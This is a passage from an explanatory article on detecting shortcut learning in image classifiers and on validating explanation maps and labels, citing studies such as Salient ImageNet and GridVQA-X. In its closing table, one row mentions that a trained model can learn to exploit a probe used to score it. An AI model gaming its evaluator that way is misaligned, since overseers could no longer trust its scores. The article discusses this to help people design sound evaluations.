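Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. People who were not warned about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3, so people became more cautious but didn't reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects a shortcut.

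*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion, that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody has identified in advance. But in a more recent experiment, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), maps again failed to separate a sound model from a flawed one. Both models had the same design and were trained to answer questions about grids of colored shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. The sound model learned to check positions. The flawed model trained on grids where every red square was in the position the question asked about, so it could answer correctly by counting all the red squares.

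The researchers measured what share of each map fell on the shapes that determine the answer. With one method, the share was about 0.44 for both models. With another, it was 0.62 for the sound model and 0.69 for the flawed one, so a developer who chose the model with the more plausible maps would have chosen the flawed one.

Adding red squares in the wrong places exposed the difference. The flawed model's accuracy fell from 100 to 49 percent overall, and to 8 percent on one group of questions with two reference shapes. It still scored 100 percent on questions that didn't involve position, which shows that it had failed to learn how to use position. The label-permutation test for tagged X-rays and the foreground preference for pictures of clothing work similarly, by changing the cue instead of inspecting the explanation.

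### Changing a cue more than once

One altered-cue test may not be enough. Kuturin and colleagues first trained their detector on real photographs stored as WebP files and generated ones stored as JPEGs. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on photographs of products that hadn't appeared in training. When they converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254 because the detector had mostly learned to recognize file formats. The evidence of AI generation had not been destroyed, since the scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 after the same conversion.

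They then converted the generated training images to WebP as well and retrained the detector. It scored 0.998 on converted test images, which seemed to confirm that the shortcut was gone. But it caught only 24.7 percent of generated images in their original format and gave a typical one a 0.04 percent probability of being generated. The conversion had left its own traces in the generated images, and the detector had apparently learned to rely on them.

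Applying the same final conversion to real and generated images raised the average score on files in their original formats by 0.176. Even then, a third of the images in a further test crossed the detector's decision threshold under at least one of eight compression histories. A developer who removes a shortcut should therefore test both on data with the known cue removed and on data in the form the model will receive in use.

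### What people checked in Salient ImageNet

Developers can have people check machine-made labels before others use them. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet* for masks that separate "core" parts of an object from "spurious" surroundings that often appear with it. The masks came from the activations of a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Individual units in such networks often respond to recognizable patterns.

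For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five units that contributed most to the class score. Workers saw the five photographs that activated each unit most, along with heat maps and images altered to exaggerate the pattern that activated it. Five workers judged whether each pattern belonged to the object and, by majority vote, classified 160 of the 1,160 class and unit pairs as spurious. Singla and Feizi then extended each decision to 65 photographs, using the unit's heat map for each photograph as the mask, which produced a dataset of 52,521 images.

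A second check tested whether the decisions could be extended to other photographs. From the 65 photographs for each spurious unit, workers compared the five with the highest activations to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 units (95 percent), a majority agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing. This supports the claim that a unit keeps its meaning across photographs, but the workers didn't check how accurately the masks covered the pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that a mask may not cover all of it. The check also left out the 1,000 core units and most of the photographs for each spurious unit.

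A rough mask could still be useful for their purpose, which was to measure how much a classifier's accuracy fell when they added noise to the marked regions. A standard network recognized drakes (male ducks) with 95.4 percent accuracy. Noise on any one spurious region, such as water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The noise only had to cover enough of the water to affect the result.

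*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images. This time, workers checked both core and spurious units. For each unit, they viewed 15 of the 260 photographs that activated it most. A majority agreed that the heat maps showed the same thing for 96.5 percent of core units and 86.8 percent of spurious ones. The training set also includes masks for photographs outside those 260, which the researchers warn may be less accurate.

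Researchers used the core masks to train new networks, adding noise outside the masks and penalizing gradients there. Accuracy on test images with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0 to 63.9 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. But the training and test masks came from the same units. If those units consistently missed a duck's feet, training would teach the network not to rely on the feet, and this would raise its test score.

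Singla and colleagues widened the test masks by up to 30 pixels on each side, which probably restored many missing parts. They also documented how they made the masks, so readers can identify the shared source. Hand-drawn outlines for some of the test images would show how much of the 12-point gain did not depend on the units' mistakes.

### Choosing tests

A human-labeled test set can be small if the developer chooses the images carefully. Suppose boats appear in 2 percent of a collection. A random sample of 50 photographs would contain no boats 36 percent of the time, so it could miss the mislabeled water. Choosing 25 photographs of boats on water would avoid this. If the IoU varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 25 would have a standard error of 0.04, small enough to tell 0.55 from 0.97. The people drawing the outlines should not see the teacher's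 masks first, because the masks could influence where they draw the edges.

Records of where labels came from help a developer decide what to check. For example, *An Error Budget for Shuffled Multimodal Windows in the 3rd WEAR Challenge* (2026), a paper on activity recognition, describes finding mislabeled stretches in one participant's data and replacing those labels with its own system's output. It records which labels were replaced, which version of the system produced the new ones and how those were likely to be wrong. The system had marked 415 of 1,419 segments as activities, compared with 634 under a simpler rule, so it probably missed some activities.

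The final system scored 0.9381 with the pseudo-labels and 0.9374 with the pseudo-labeled stretches left out. Because nobody had independently checked the pseudo-labels, the authors recommend the lower score as the conservative estimate. The difference is tiny, but readers can choose between the scores only because the authors kept a record.

The same precaution applies when a language model labels the training data and also grades the result, as Gemini did in the experiment on false claims. Each test in the table can expose a particular error but misses others.

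| Error | Test that can expose it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The student copies background that the teacher labeled as object | Compare its masks with independent human outlines, and count the background pixels for each class | Classes and backgrounds missing from the sample |
| The training and test labels share the same mistakes | Check the recorded origin of both, then relabel part of the test set independently | Mistakes that the new labelers also make |
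| The model relies on a shortcut | Add, remove or swap the cue, and test on data in the form the model will receive in use | Cues that nobody thinks to change |
| The map doesn't depend on what the model learned | Randomize the weights or training labels, and compare the maps | Maps that depend on the model but still misrepresent it |
| The map highlights regions the model doesn't use | Delete those regions in several ways, and compare the effect with random deletions | Evidence spread too widely for any one region to matter |
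| Training changed the explanations but not the behavior | Alter the cue, and use an attribution method that played no part in training | Weaknesses that the attribution methods share |
| The same model labeled the data and graded the result | Have people or an unrelated model grade a sample | Errors that both graders make |
| The trained model has learned to exploit a probe | Compare the probe's scores on new outputs with exact answers or new human labels | Rare failures that don't appear in the sample |
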